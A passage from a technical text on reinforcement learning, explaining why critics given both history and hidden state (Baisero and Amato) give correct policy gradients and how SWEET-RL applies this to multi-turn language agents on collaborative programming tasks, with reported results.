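Baisero and Amato show that giving the critic the state instead of the history is generally a mistake. The state determines how the environment will behave, but the agent chooses its actions based on its history. At the refund form, the four agents that read "refunded" will succeed and the four that garbled the command will fail, although the database is the same for all eight. A critic that sees only the database has to predict 0.5 for each of them.

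They prove that such critics generally have no well-defined value for each state, because computing one requires averaging over histories of every possible length, and no fixed distribution over those histories exists. They also prove that the value can be biased even when it is well defined, since two histories can support the same belief about the state but lead the agent to act differently. The bias disappears if each observation corresponds to exactly one state and the agent acts only on its latest observation, but such a problem is almost fully observable.

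These values cause harm when they are used to judge what an action led to. With full returns, or with GAE at γ = λ = 1, the critic serves only as a baseline fixed before the action, so even a state-only critic leaves the expected gradient correct. At lower λ, the value of the next state enters the advantage, so the action of reading the order loses credit, as it does in CRBC.

The remedy is to give the critic both history and state. Baisero and Amato prove that

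V(h) = E[ V(h, s) | h ]

and that the policy gradient stays correct with the corresponding action values. After the garbled command, for example, the agent issues the refund without checking. V(h, s) is 1 if no refund exists and 0 if one does, and the average over the agent's belief is 0.7, its true chance of success.

Baisero and Amato tested the critics on eight navigation tasks in which agents had to find and remember information, with 20 runs for each setting. The critic that received both the history and the state was the only one that learned the two Heaven-Hell tasks, where the agent must visit a priest to find out which exit is safe. It also did best on two shopping tasks and matched the best alternative on the other four. The state-only critic was competitive on just one task. Since V(h) already contains all the information the gradient needs, Baisero and Amato suggest that the state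 helps by saving the critic from having to summarise a long history.

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language agents. In its programming tasks, the agent gets an incomplete description of a function and has up to ten rounds to question a simulated colleague who can see a reference solution. The reward is 1 if the agent's code passes ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

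The critic is a language model that reads both the conversation and the reference solution, which the agent never sees. It learns from pairs of attempts at the same task, scoring the turns so that the better attempt gets the higher total. For each turn, the software then samples 16 possible responses and trains the agent to prefer those the critic ranks in the top half to those in the bottom half.

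| Method, Llama-3.1-8B | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful attempts | 28.2% |
| Preference training on whole attempts | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL without the reference solution | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

Giving the turn-by-turn critic the hidden information added 9.2 points. Without it, the critic did worse than preference training on whole attempts. The critic also needed enough data, and SWEET-RL did worse than preference training when it had only 3,000 training attempts.

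SWEET-RL's critic has both inputs that Baisero and Amato call for, but their proof does not cover it because they average exact values over the hidden state, while Zhou and colleagues rank responses with learned scores. A critic that knows the solution may rank a lucky guess above a useful question, and rankings do not guarantee that such luck cancels out. The higher success rate suggests that this problem did not outweigh the critic's benefit here. The method also needs a reference solution for every training task, which a company would have for simulated customers but seldom for real ones.
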